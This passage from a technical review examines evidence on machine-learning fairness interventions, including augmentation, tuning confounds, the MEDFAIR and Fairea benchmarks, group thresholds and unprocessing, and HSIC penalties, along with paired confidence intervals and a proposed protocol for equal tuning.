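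A 2022 survey by Meade and colleagues was less encouraging about dropout and word swapping. It compared them with three other debiasing techniques and found that the most effective was Self-Debias, which changes how a model generates text and needs no retraining. Better scores on the bias tests often came with worse language modelling. A model that has become worse at predicting words in general may also have weaker stereotypes, so a lower bias score does not establish that either method acted on gender in particular.

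Counterfactual augmentation has another side effect. A sentence without gendered words produces an identical copy, so the method partly just repeats the data. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, proposed keeping only the most useful copies. They score a sentence $s$ by how much the model's output changes when the gendered words are swapped to give $s'$:

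$$\text{GE}(s) = \lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert_2$$

Sentences without gendered words score zero. On three datasets of sexist or toxic comments, the selected examples gave better fairness than full augmentation, with no more than half as much data. AUC fell by at most 3% compared with the original BERT and RoBERTa models.

Zayed and colleagues tried many combinations of original and swapped sentences and kept the fairest. Full augmentation is one of those combinations, so some of the advantage may come from having more attempts. They compared their method with ordinary training and the two counterfactual methods, but not with stronger dropout or another generic regularizer. Their fairness tests use artificial sentences that differ only in gender. These tests directly measure dependence on gendered words, but not whether the classifier makes more mistakes on real comments about women.

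### Larger vision-language models

NH-Fair tested twelve large vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 by giving them a photograph and a question, such as whether the person has wavy hair, without training them on the datasets. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each of four families, with results averaged over the five non-medical datasets. The last row, calculated from the same paper's results, shows the small ResNet-18 that Tan and colleagues trained with ERM on each dataset.

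| Model | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B to 34B | 68.2 → 70.8 | 66.1 → 66.9 | 3.9 → 7.3 | 12.1 → 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 72B | 77.4 → 78.4 | 75.7 → 76.3 | 2.9 → 3.4 | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | 67.3 → 75.8 | 61.6 → 74.4 | 10.5 → 3.2 | 10.9 → 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 11B to 90B | 74.5 → 76.0 | 69.3 → 70.5 | 10.1 → 11.1 | 12.0 → 8.7 |
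| ResNet-18 with ERM | 79.9 | 78.1 | 3.4 | 12.3 |

In all four model families, the largest model had better overall and worst-group accuracy than the smallest, but the accuracy gap widened in three. Tan and colleagues conclude that scale does not reliably improve fairness and that the choice of model family matters more. The equalized-odds gap, however, narrowed in all four. Accuracy did not always rise with size, as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was less accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one.

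The accuracy gap and the equalized-odds gap can move in opposite directions when a model gives most people the same answer. On CelebA, the largest LLaVA model was 44.8% accurate, compared with 50.2% for the smallest. The largest model had a wider accuracy gap (20.8 points versus 5.9) but a narrower equalized-odds gap (2.6 versus 11.2). It probably answered that nearly everyone had wavy hair, which more women than men have, so its errors would have depended mainly on how common wavy hair was in each group.

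ERM had higher average accuracy than any of the twelve vision-language models, both overall and for the worst-served group, but also a larger equalized-odds gap. Much of that difference comes from Waterbirds, where the gap was 33.5 points for ERM and 6.0 for the largest Qwen model. ERM learned from photographs in which the background usually predicted the bird, and the vision-language models never trained on them. Avoiding a biased training set may therefore matter more here than having a better representation. Newer models may well be more accurate on these tasks, but higher accuracy alone would not show that they depend less on the sensitive attribute.

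### Language models on tabular data

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compared eight conventional bias mitigation methods with eight that work through a language model's prompt, using data on income, reoffending and credit. The prompts describe each person in words and may include, for instance, equal numbers of worked examples from each group, or worked examples with some labels changed. On average, the conventional methods did 48% to 60% better on the fairness measures and had 11% higher accuracy. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, and using stronger models did not change the ranking.

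The two kinds of method also had very different amounts of data, since a prompt holds only a few examples and a conventional classifier trains on the full training set. The researchers therefore fine-tuned language models on the full set as well, which greatly improved their results. The fine-tuned models predicted significantly better than the conventional methods in 37.5% of comparisons but were not significantly fairer in any.

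Earlier studies had reported better results for prompting, and the paper attributes much of this to test sets with equal numbers in every cell, meaning every combination of group and label. Using such test sets improved the language models' fairness scores by 36% to 138%. Part of the improvement in demographic parity is arithmetic. On the Adult data, even a perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of about 19.5 points, because men's and women's shares of high earners differ by that much. On a test set with equal cells, it has no gap. True and false positive rates are calculated within each cell, so rebalancing the test set should not systematically change them, and improvements in equalized odds would need another explanation.

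## Hyperparameter tuning and random variation as rival explanations

Every method compared so far has hyperparameters, which are settings the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree. Tuning means training with several combinations of settings and keeping the one with the best validation result. If researchers tune a new fairness method but run the baseline once at its default settings, the new method may outperform the baseline because of the tuning.

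Suppose the scores of the candidates in a search follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 5 candidates will be about 1.2 points above the average, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If the candidates differ because some settings are better, the gain carries over to new data, and a search would probably have improved the baseline too. If they differ only by chance, the gain disappears on new data, but it still appears in the published result if the researchers chose the best candidate by its test score.

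Fairness methods often have more candidate configurations to tune over than other methods, even when nobody intends it. A fairness penalty adds its strength as a hyperparameter, so trying three strengths with every learning rate triples the number of configurations.

### Tuned interventions and untuned baselines

In *FairPrep* (2019), Schelter, He and colleagues inspected the code behind an earlier comparison of fairness interventions by Friedler and colleagues. Friedler's team had tuned the interventions but used default settings for the baseline classifiers to which they applied pre-processing and post-processing. They had also chosen the interventions' settings based on results on the test data.

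Schelter and colleagues ran 1,344 experiments on the German credit data to measure the effect of untuned baselines. They trained logistic regression and decision trees, either with default settings or with a search over 12 hyperparameter combinations for logistic regression and 72 for the trees. They combined these classifiers with reweighing and four other interventions, and repeated everything with 16 random seeds. The seed, a number that starts a program's random number generator, determined the data split and the random steps in training. In many cases, tuning raised accuracy and made the fairness results vary less from seed to seed. Schelter and colleagues concluded that the instability Friedler's team had reported might come from the untuned baselines.

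The experiment compares tuned and untuned versions of the same combination, so it is evidence about instability. It doesn't show that a tuned classifier without an intervention would match one with an intervention. Each test set also had only 200 people, which leaves a lot of variation that tuning can't remove.

A baseline can also perform poorly simply because of how the data were prepared. Logistic regression often scored below 50% on data about the promotion of 118 firefighters when the researchers did not rescale the numerical features to a common range. Decision trees were unaffected. An intervention that happened to include rescaling would have looked very effective compared with that logistic regression.

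### Tuning with a fairness limit

Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, tested how far tuning could go in place of a specialized fairness method. Their algorithm, FairBO, looks for the most accurate model whose gap stays below a limit $\varepsilon$. It works as follows:

1. Train models with five random combinations of settings, and record each one's validation error and gap.
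2. Fit two statistical models to these results, one that predicts the error $e(h)$ for any untried settings $h$ and one that predicts the gap $c(h)$. Both give a range of uncertainty.
3. Choose the next settings to try by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; e_{\text{best}} - e(h))\big] \cdot P\big(c(h) \le \varepsilon\big)$$

4. Train with those settings, add the results and repeat until the budget runs out.

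The first factor is the expected improvement over $e_{\text{best}}$, the lowest error so far among models within the limit. The second is the probability that the new model will be within the limit. Settings with an expected improvement of 1 point and a 20% chance of meeting the limit score 0.2, while settings with 0.4 points and a 90% chance score 0.36, so the algorithm tries the second settings. Until it has found a model within the limit, it uses only the second factor.

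FairBO is a fairness-aware method because computing $c(h)$ requires group labels for the validation data, although the individual models are not trained for fairness. The two controls were random search and ordinary Bayesian optimization, which minimizes only error. Even the controls were partly fairness-aware, because Perrone and colleagues reported the most accurate model from each search that met the fairness limit.

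With random forests on Adult and a demographic parity limit of 5 points, FairBO reached its best solution five times faster than random search. In one run shown in detail, ordinary Bayesian optimization kept trying accurate models with large parity gaps and never found one within the limit. Random search found only models about as accurate as a classifier that predicts low income for everyone. Tuning for accuracy alone was therefore not enough in that run, and including the fairness limit in the search made a difference.

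The table compares FairBO on a linear model with specialized methods, each with 100 tuning trials and a limit of 10 points. The entries are validation errors in percent.

| Method | Adult | German credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERM, a fairness constraint in training | 16.4 | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| Zafar's method, a fairness constraint in training | 18.7 | 27.2 | 41.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 23.7 | 22.7 | 32.7 |
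| FERM as pre-processing | 22.8 | 23.1 | 34.3 |
| SMOTE, with the sensitive attribute removed | 17.8 | 20.6 | 32.1 |
| FairBO | 17.5 | 19.6 | 30.7 |

Only FERM with its constraint applied during training had lower errors than FairBO, by 1 to 2 points. Some of the other comparisons mean little. Adversarial debiasing has an error of 23.7% on Adult, the same as a classifier that predicts low income for everyone, so FairBO only beat a useless model there. The researchers also picked each winner on the same validation data they used to calculate the published error. With 100 trials and only 300 people in the German validation set, the German errors are probably all too low.

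Perrone and colleagues then measured which settings most influenced the demographic parity gap, using 1,000 randomly configured models for each combination of learner and dataset. The most influential setting was usually one that controls regularization. For random forests it was maximum tree depth, and for linear models it was the strength of the penalty on large weights. For neural networks it was the learning rate, which limits how closely a network can fit the data in a fixed number of epochs.

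Their explanation starts from a linear model that includes the sensitive attribute as a feature with weight $w_a$. If the attribute is unrelated to the other features, changing a person's group changes their score by $w_a$, which alters the prediction only if the score is within $w_a$ of the threshold. Stronger regularization shrinks $w_a$, so fewer predictions depend on group. But it also shrinks the other weights, until in the extreme case everyone gets the same prediction. Regularization can therefore reduce a demographic parity gap by making the model less responsive to every feature, and this is no reason to expect fewer errors in the worse-served group.

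### The optimizer as a hidden advantage

Deep image classifiers have many more settings to choose. In the NH-Fair benchmark, Tan and colleagues studied which ones matter for ERM. They recommend focusing tuning on the optimizer (the rule for updating the network's parameters based on its errors), its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights. Depth, batch size (the number of images per update) and weight decay mattered less or had inconsistent effects.

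They tried four optimizers, six batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 and four network depths from 18 to 101 layers. For each kind of choice, they calculated how much the average results varied between the options, using five measures on each of seven datasets. The optimizer caused the most variation in 23 of the 35 cases. The main exception was Waterbirds, where replacing the 18-layer network with a 50-layer one reduced the equalized-odds gap from 33.5 to 19.5 points, far more than RandAugment did.

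Some of this variation is chance. On HAM10000, the accuracy gap between groups varied by about 2 points from run to run with the same optimizer. Averages over five runs would differ by about 0.8 points even if the optimizer had no effect, which is more than the published difference of 0.68. On CelebA, the runs were much more consistent, and the optimizer's effect on the gap was about four times what chance would produce.

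The study also casts doubt on the benchmark's main comparison, whose hyperparameter search covered only two optimizers, SGD and Adam, and fixed the batch size at 256. The table shows ERM's worst-group accuracy (AUC for HAM10000 and Fitz17k) with each optimizer, next to RandAugment's result in the main comparison.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam | AdamW | Adagrad | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.76 | 82.85 | 83.30 | 83.62 | 83.89 |
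| UTKFace | 90.51 | 91.78 | 91.67 | 91.27 | 92.19 |
| FairFace | 64.64 | 66.34 | 66.79 | 66.83 | 67.69 |
| Facet | 64.25 | 63.09 | 62.23 | 62.99 | 64.94 |
| HAM10000 | 84.68 | 81.74 | 84.38 | 81.98 | 84.67 |
| Fitz17k | 88.39 | 87.91 | 90.45 | 90.40 | 90.15 |
| Waterbirds | 83.72 | 84.20 | 86.25 | 87.10 | 84.52 |

RandAugment's clearest gains for the worse-served group were on FairFace and Fitz17k. On Fitz17k, ERM with AdamW did slightly better than RandAugment. On FairFace, ERM with a batch size of 64 reached 67.43%, closing most of the gap with RandAugment. RandAugment might improve with the same changes, so these results are not evidence against augmentation itself, but they show that a setting outside the hyperparameter search can matter as much as the method being tested.

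### MEDFAIR

Zong and colleagues (2022) ran the largest comparison on medical images in *MEDFAIR*. They trained over 7,000 models on ten datasets, which range from 370,955 chest X-rays to brain scan collections of a few hundred images or fewer. The sensitive attributes were age, sex, race and skin type, giving 18 combinations of dataset and attribute. They compared ERM with ten other methods, and gave each method 20 trials of Bayesian optimization per combination and three runs with different seeds.

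Two of the ten methods, SWAD and SAM, don't use group labels in training. SWAD averages a network's parameters over many training steps, and SAM looks for parameters that keep the loss low even when they are changed slightly. Their designers wanted networks that generalize better, so both can serve as general-purpose controls.

Of 17 earlier papers that Zong and colleagues reviewed, five did not specify how they had selected their models, and the rest used a variety of rules. *MEDFAIR* therefore compares three:

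- Overall selection takes the model with the best validation result for all patients together.
- Minimax Pareto selection first discards any model that another one beats for some group without being worse for any other. It then takes the model with the highest AUC in its worst group.
- Distance-to-optimal selection takes the model closest to the best AUC that any candidate achieved in each group, the rule NH-Fair later used for ERM.

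Replacing overall selection with minimax Pareto selection raised ERM's worst-group AUC by about one point on average. The effect was less than a point on the two large X-ray datasets, but on small datasets it ranged from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 7. Average rank on this measure improved significantly, from 2.53 to 1.49. ERM's average rank for overall AUC worsened from 1.56 to 2.29, a decline the researchers describe as not significant. With three rules and 18 combinations, the threshold for significance is 0.78 places, so the decline of 0.73 was just below it.

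The main comparison used minimax Pareto selection and ranked the eleven methods from best to worst for each combination. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would by chance, and a Nemenyi test then compares each pair. The table gives the average ranks.

| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | No | 2.79 | 6.41 | 2.80 |
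| LAFTR | Yes | 4.55 | 5.58 | 5.25 |
| ODR, separates sensitive from other information | Yes | 4.79 | 5.71 | 4.74 |
| ERM | No | 5.12 | 5.64 | 4.63 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 5.69 | 5.20 | 6.32 |
| Group resampling | Yes | 6.13 | 7.49 | 5.52 |
| CFair | Yes | 6.60 | 6.38 | 6.22 |
| LNL, unlearns the sensitive attribute | Yes | 7.05 | 5.64 | 7.80 |
| DomainInd, one classifier per group on a shared encoder | Yes | 7.10 | 6.48 | 6.72 |
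| SAM | No | 7.83 | 6.35 | 7.67 |
| EnD, separates sensitive from other information | Yes | 8.19 | 5.35 | 8.33 |

No method was significantly better than ERM on any measure. The same was true on images from another hospital or type of scanner. SWAD, a method designed without fairness in mind, ranked best on both worst-group and overall AUC, but like RandAugment in NH-Fair, it did not narrow the gap.

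With eleven methods and 18 combinations, the Nemenyi test requires two average ranks to differ by about 3.6 places. SWAD and ERM differ by 2.3, so the difference is not significant, even though SWAD had a higher worst-group AUC than ERM in 14 of the 18 combinations. A sign test, which only counts wins, would give $p = 0.03$ for this pair alone. That test is too lenient because it treats SWAD as the only candidate and ignores that several combinations use the same images. The Nemenyi test allows for all 55 pairs of methods, which makes a false alarm unlikely but a real improvement easy to miss.

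Every method got 20 tuning trials, but ERM has one setting to tune, the learning rate, and ODR has five, so the trials cover ERM's options much more thoroughly. Training stopped when worst-group AUC on the validation data no longer improved, so every method, including ERM, used group labels for validation.

### Why a non-significant difference is not a tie

A claim of equivalence needs a confidence interval that lies entirely within a margin set in advance, as Krishnamachari advises. Pairing the runs can make the interval narrow enough. The table illustrates this with invented worst-group accuracies for ERM and a fairness method on the same five random splits of a dataset.

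| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.0 | 84.0 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Fairness method | 82.0 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the researchers treat the two rows as unrelated samples, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −1.4 to 3.4 points. They could not claim that the fairness method is better, because the interval includes zero, or that the two methods are equivalent, because it extends beyond the 2-point margin.

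Most of the variation comes from the splits, some of which are harder than others for both methods. Calculating the difference within each split removes it. With $n$ splits, an average difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s_d$ of the differences, the interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 for five splits, and $s_d$ is 0.35, which gives an interval from 0.6 to 1.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so the fairness method is better, but it lies within the 2-point margin the researchers chose, so the difference is too small to matter by that standard. Without pairing, they would need about 22 runs per method to narrow the interval to one point either side.

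The average ranks in *MEDFAIR* can't support a claim of equivalence, because they don't measure how large a difference is. Its results are also very uncertain for some datasets. The test set for one collection of lung scans has about 60 patients, with roughly 16 in the smaller age group. Retraining with new seeds does not reduce that uncertainty if the same 16 patients stay in the test set.

### Rankings that depend on the settings

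Giving every method the same settings favours the methods that those settings suit. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) re-examined an earlier benchmark that had used a single configuration. The best method overall in that benchmark was HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. Ganesh and colleagues ran the same seven bias mitigation methods on seven tabular datasets, but varied the batch size, learning rate and network architecture.

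On Adult, two other penalty methods matched or beat HSIC under some configurations. With large batches and a high learning rate, most methods that had done well elsewhere failed to train properly, while LAFTR and another previously unremarkable adversarial method gave good fairness scores. HSIC also lost its lead on the small COMPAS and German credit datasets. The smaller batches used there may have put it at a disadvantage, because HSIC estimates dependence by comparing the people within a batch.

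The researchers then searched over all the configurations and kept each method's best trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German credit. The researchers concluded that evaluation settings can make one method appear superior. However, they searched over random seeds as well as settings, so some of the best trade-offs may be lucky runs. They also judged similarity from plots, without defining how close results had to be to count as similar. Because they compared the fairness methods with one another, the results do not show that tuned ERM would match them.

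Random variation changes individuals' predictions even when it leaves the averages unchanged. Among ERM models of similar accuracy on Adult, 17% of people received different predictions depending on the model. For the seven fairness methods, the figure was between 28% and 47%.

### Reweighting in models of student knowledge

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested reweighting with more attention to chance. They studied knowledge tracing, in which a model predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Teaching software uses these predictions to decide what a student should practise. They trained four network architectures on two datasets, Eedi (15.9 million answers to mathematics questions) and OULAD (166,875 assignments from the UK's Open University), and calculated the weights with the reweighing formula.

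They measured bias with ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. Each curve plots a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. An ABROCA of zero means the curves are identical.

| Architecture | OULAD by gender, ordinary training | OULAD by gender, reweighted | Eedi by poverty, ordinary training | Eedi by poverty, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
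| DKVMN | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| AKT | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Reweighting changed ABROCA on OULAD by at most 0.0014. Retraining the ordinary models with other seeds changed it by up to 0.0034, so a researcher with one run per method could have reported a small improvement or deterioration by chance.

Dang and colleagues tested the differences by drawing random samples of students with replacement and evaluating both models on each sample. For three of the four architectures, the 95% intervals for the effect of reweighting were as narrow as ±0.0003. This is much better evidence of a negligible effect than a non-significant test alone, but the intervals do not include variation between training runs, so it applies only to the particular networks they trained.

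The method could detect small differences elsewhere. On Eedi, AKT's ABROCA was 0.005 higher than DKT's, with an interval from 0.0025 to 0.0068, and the result was almost the same across three training seeds. Reweighting left AKT's ABROCA at 0.023, though the researchers ran it with only one seed on this dataset.

These results are consistent with reweighing's success on Adult. ABROCA depends on how a model ranks cases within each group, while reweighing probably works mainly by raising or lowering a group's scores. Adding the same amount to every score in a group changes the group's positive rate at a fixed threshold but not its ROC curve.

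OULAD records marks out of 100, so before any training the researchers had to choose a cut-off for counting a mark as a correct answer. This choice also affected the audit. The gender difference under ordinary training was significant with a cut-off of 40 or 70 but not with 60.

### A protocol for equal tuning

A comparison between a fairness method and a general-purpose control can rule out most of these explanations if the researchers take the following steps.

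1. **Fix the criteria first.** Choose the main fairness measure, the selection rule and the equivalence margin before training any models. Otherwise it is possible to pick whichever measure or cut-off gives the preferred answer.
2. **Give each method the same search budget.** Search the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, regularization and augmentation strength over the same ranges, separately for each method. Forcing one learning rate on all of them would have handicapped SAM in *MEDFAIR*, which needed a higher one than the rest.
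3. **Report results at several budgets.** An equal number of trials favours methods with few settings, and equal computing time favours fast ones. HSIC took up to 50% longer than ERM in the runs by Ganesh and colleagues. Showing the best validation result after 5, 20 and 100 trials lets a reader see whether the ranking depends on the budget.
4. **Select every model by the same rule.** This includes the baseline, and the selection should use only validation data. If the rule requires group labels, a second selection by average accuracy shows what a developer without labels could expect, which in earlier experiments was often more than 10 points lower in the worst cell.
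5. **Repeat the chosen settings in pairs.** Train both methods again on the same new splits, with several seeds, and report every run. Seeds are for measuring variation, so nobody should choose the best one.
6. **Give an interval for the difference.** Calculate it within each pair of runs, and resample the people in the test set as well, since a small group's result may depend on a handful of them.

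The repeated training takes a lot of computing time. *MEDFAIR* used the equivalent of nine months on one graphics processor, even with only 20 trials per search and three final runs. A team with less computing time can test fewer methods before it cuts trials or repeated runs. Comparing one intervention with its closest control is a single planned test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

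## Comparing methods that give up different amounts of accuracy

Equal tuning makes each method's results more reliable, but it doesn't settle which method is better when one is more accurate and the other has the smaller gap. Suppose ERM is 82% accurate with a demographic parity gap of 30 points, method X is 76% accurate with a gap of 12 points, and method Y is 80% accurate with a gap of 28 points. To rank X and Y from a table of these figures, a reader also needs to know how much accuracy is worth giving up for a given reduction in the gap.

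### What random changes achieve

The ERM figures come from the invented classifier for groups A and B. Each group has 100 people, and the true label is positive for 50 people in A and 20 in B. A constant classifier that gives everyone a negative prediction classifies the other 130 people correctly, so its accuracy is 65%. It satisfies demographic parity exactly because neither group receives any positive predictions. It also satisfies equalized odds because the true and false positive rates are zero in both groups. If a positive prediction means a loan, this classifier meets both criteria by denying everyone a loan.

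A developer can move gradually from ERM to the constant classifier by choosing a share $p$ of the predictions at random and making them negative. On average, in percent and percentage points,

$$\text{accuracy} = 82 - 17p, \qquad \text{gap} = 30\,(1-p)$$

| Share of predictions overwritten | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.0 | 30 | 20 |
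| 20% | 78.6 | 24 | 16 |
| 50% | 73.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 80% | 68.4 | 6 | 4 |
| 100% | 65.0 | 0 | 0 |

Overwriting half the predictions halves both gaps, but lowers the true positive rate from 80% to 40% in group A and from 60% to 30% in group B.

These formulas let us compare X and Y with overwriting predictions at random. Overwriting enough predictions to reduce the gap to 12 points leaves an accuracy of 71.8%, which X beats by 4.2 points. Overwriting one prediction in fifteen reduces the gap to 28 points and leaves an accuracy of 80.9%, so Y does slightly worse than random overwriting.

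Max Hort, Jie Zhang, Federica Sarro and Mark Harman turned this idea into a benchmark called Fairea, which they presented at ESEC/FSE (2021), a software engineering conference. As *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) describes, Fairea replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with other labels, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. The accuracy and bias at each step form a line on a graph. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), which used Fairea to assess 17 methods, divides the graph into five regions. Three are for methods that improve both accuracy and fairness, worsen both, or improve accuracy but worsen fairness. The other two, one on each side of the line, are for methods that improve fairness but lose accuracy.

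Few of the publications Hort and colleagues surveyed include such a check, and it is easy to pass because random changes are as likely to overturn a confident prediction as a borderline one. Beating them shows only that a method chooses whom to reclassify better than chance.

### Group thresholds as a stronger benchmark

Group-specific thresholds change only the predictions closest to the decision boundary, so they are much harder to beat. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that earlier comparisons put these thresholds at a disadvantage. Researchers usually set them to equalize error rates exactly but allowed rival methods to leave some gap. The rivals also often started from a better underlying model, so their advantage may have had nothing to do with how they reduced the gap.

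To correct the first problem, Cruz and Hardt choose the most accurate set of thresholds that keeps the differences in true and false positive rates within a limit $r$. For every pair of groups $A$ and $B$,

$$\big|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=A,\, y=k) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=B,\, y=k)\big| \le r \qquad \text{for } k = 0, 1$$

To correct the second, they introduce *unprocessing*, which takes any trained model, including one trained with a fairness constraint, and sets its group thresholds for maximum accuracy with no limit on the gap. All the models can then be compared by how accurate their scores are when fairness is not required.

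For example, suppose ERM is 82% accurate with an equalized-odds gap of 20 points, and a fairness method is 79% accurate with a gap of 5. If unprocessing raises the fairness method's accuracy to only 81%, ERM has the better scores. Cruz and Hardt would then expect ERM to be at least 79% accurate when its thresholds are set to limit its gap to 5 points.

Unprocessing barely changes a model trained without constraints, for a reason that follows from calibration. If a person's score $s$ is the true probability of a positive label, a positive prediction has an expected cost of $(1-s)\,c_{FP}$ and a negative one $s\,c_{FN}$, where $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. The positive prediction is cheaper when $s$ exceeds

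$$t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

The best threshold is the same for every group, and it is 50% when the two kinds of error are equally bad. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group, so the usual threshold is close to the best one.

Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible in squared error, then setting a separate threshold on those scores for each group gives a classifier close to the best one with equalized odds. Other researchers later constructed cases in which thresholds do much worse. Cruz and Hardt wanted to know whether such cases occur in real data.

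They combined four ordinary learners with five fairness methods. Two of the methods transform the data and three constrain the training. Together with the ordinary learners on their own, this made 20 algorithms, and they trained each with 50 random combinations of settings. The main experiment used five tasks from US census surveys, such as predicting income or commuting time, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people per task and four racial groups. They repeated it with only the two largest groups and added a medical survey, for a total of 11,000 models. For each task they

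1. trained 1,000 models;
2. unprocessed all of them on validation data and picked the most accurate;
3. set group thresholds for that single model at every limit $r$, in steps of one percentage point;
4. compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

In every experiment, the thresholds matched or beat all the other models at every gap size, within the 95% confidence intervals. Finding the thresholds usually took seconds, while one of the constrained training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

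The most accurate model came from ordinary training on only two of the five census tasks, so this is not a clear victory for training without fairness. On the other three, it came from a fairness method, which evidently helped by producing more accurate scores. Chance may have contributed, because all five of the most accurate models used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, and only 50 of the 300 boosted models per task were ordinary ones. On the income task, the unprocessed fairness models and the ordinary models had similar accuracy and similar gaps, so the constraints had probably changed the underlying scores very little.

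Even when the model is trained without regard to fairness, the whole procedure is fairness-aware, because it uses group labels both to choose the thresholds and to apply them to each new person. The experiment therefore cannot show which training method is best for developers who are not allowed to use group membership in decisions. It also covers only equalized odds on tabular data.

Exact equality has another drawback. If a model ranks people more accurately in group A than in group B, there may be no threshold for A that gives the same pair of error rates as B's. The procedure then has to make some of A's decisions at random, which makes them worse without helping B. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need for random decisions.

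### When threshold adjustment backfires

Narla (September 2026) found in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that thresholds can also widen a gap. The study applied the threshold tool from Fairlearn, an open-source fairness package, to 21 combinations of dataset and model. With demographic parity as the goal, the gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points.

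The five failures among the large gaps seem to come from how the experiment measured gaps and chose thresholds. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest groups, so a few people can determine it when a group is small, and the COMPAS test data contain only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. For logistic regression, the published gap rose from 54.5 to 71.4 points, but the gap among groups with at least 30 people fell from 38.5 to 18.7. Limiting the comparison to these larger groups also reversed three other failures.

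The last failure involved a random forest that predicted students' grades. The forest had fitted its training data perfectly, and the tool had used those same data to choose thresholds, even though scores on training data that a model fits perfectly are a poor guide to its scores on new cases. The gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points, but it fell to 0.7 points when the thresholds were chosen on held-out data. Cruz and Hardt had avoided this problem by using validation data.

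The evidence of harm to models that are already nearly fair is thin. The three increases were 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and the two larger ones came from a single dataset of farm loans. The tool also chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, while the original models used the default threshold. With gradient boosting, the share of farm loans predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, which allows a larger gap even if the fairness constraint had no effect.

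On consumer loans, the same change made a poor result look good. Gradient boosting had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97. But the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% defaulted. A control that maximizes balanced accuracy with one threshold for everyone would be needed to separate the two causes. Narla acknowledges that the study did not include one, so its accuracy losses also combine the effects of the constraint and the new objective.

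### Evidence for explicit fairness objectives

A developer who cannot use group membership at prediction time has to reduce the gap before or during training. The *Fair Fairness Benchmark* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of methods that act during training, with 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. It compared ERM against gap penalties, two adversarial methods and two penalties on statistical dependence.

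The best overall trade-off came from one of the dependence penalties, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of $n$ people, a standard estimate is

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of people's predictions, and $L$ contains the similarity between their sensitive attributes. $H$ subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The result is large when people from the same group tend to receive similar predictions. If similarity is measured in the simplest way, by multiplying the two values, HSIC for two groups is proportional to the squared gap between their average scores. More flexible measures also detect differences in how the scores spread around the average, which an ordinary gap penalty does not detect.

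HSIC worked best on tabular data, where it reduced gaps with little loss of accuracy, but did less well on images. One of the adversarial methods gave erratic results. For most of the others, a heavier weight on the fairness term produced a smaller gap, so developers could choose their own trade-off. This is good evidence that the fairness objective affects the gap, since a side effect of some other change in training would probably not vary with that weight. Retraining ERM changed the gap little by comparison. On Adult, its demographic parity gap by sex was 16.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7 over ten runs.

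A heavy penalty can also narrow a gap by pushing a model towards giving everyone the same prediction, and accuracy does not always reveal this. Han and colleagues divided each method's results by ERM's before combining datasets. On Adult, always predicting the more common label achieves 88% of ERM's accuracy. On KDDCensus, another income dataset, only one person in 16 has the rarer label, so always predicting the more common one achieves 99% of ERM's accuracy with no gap. The benchmark also reports AUC, which is a safer measure here because it falls to 50% when a model gives everyone the same prediction.

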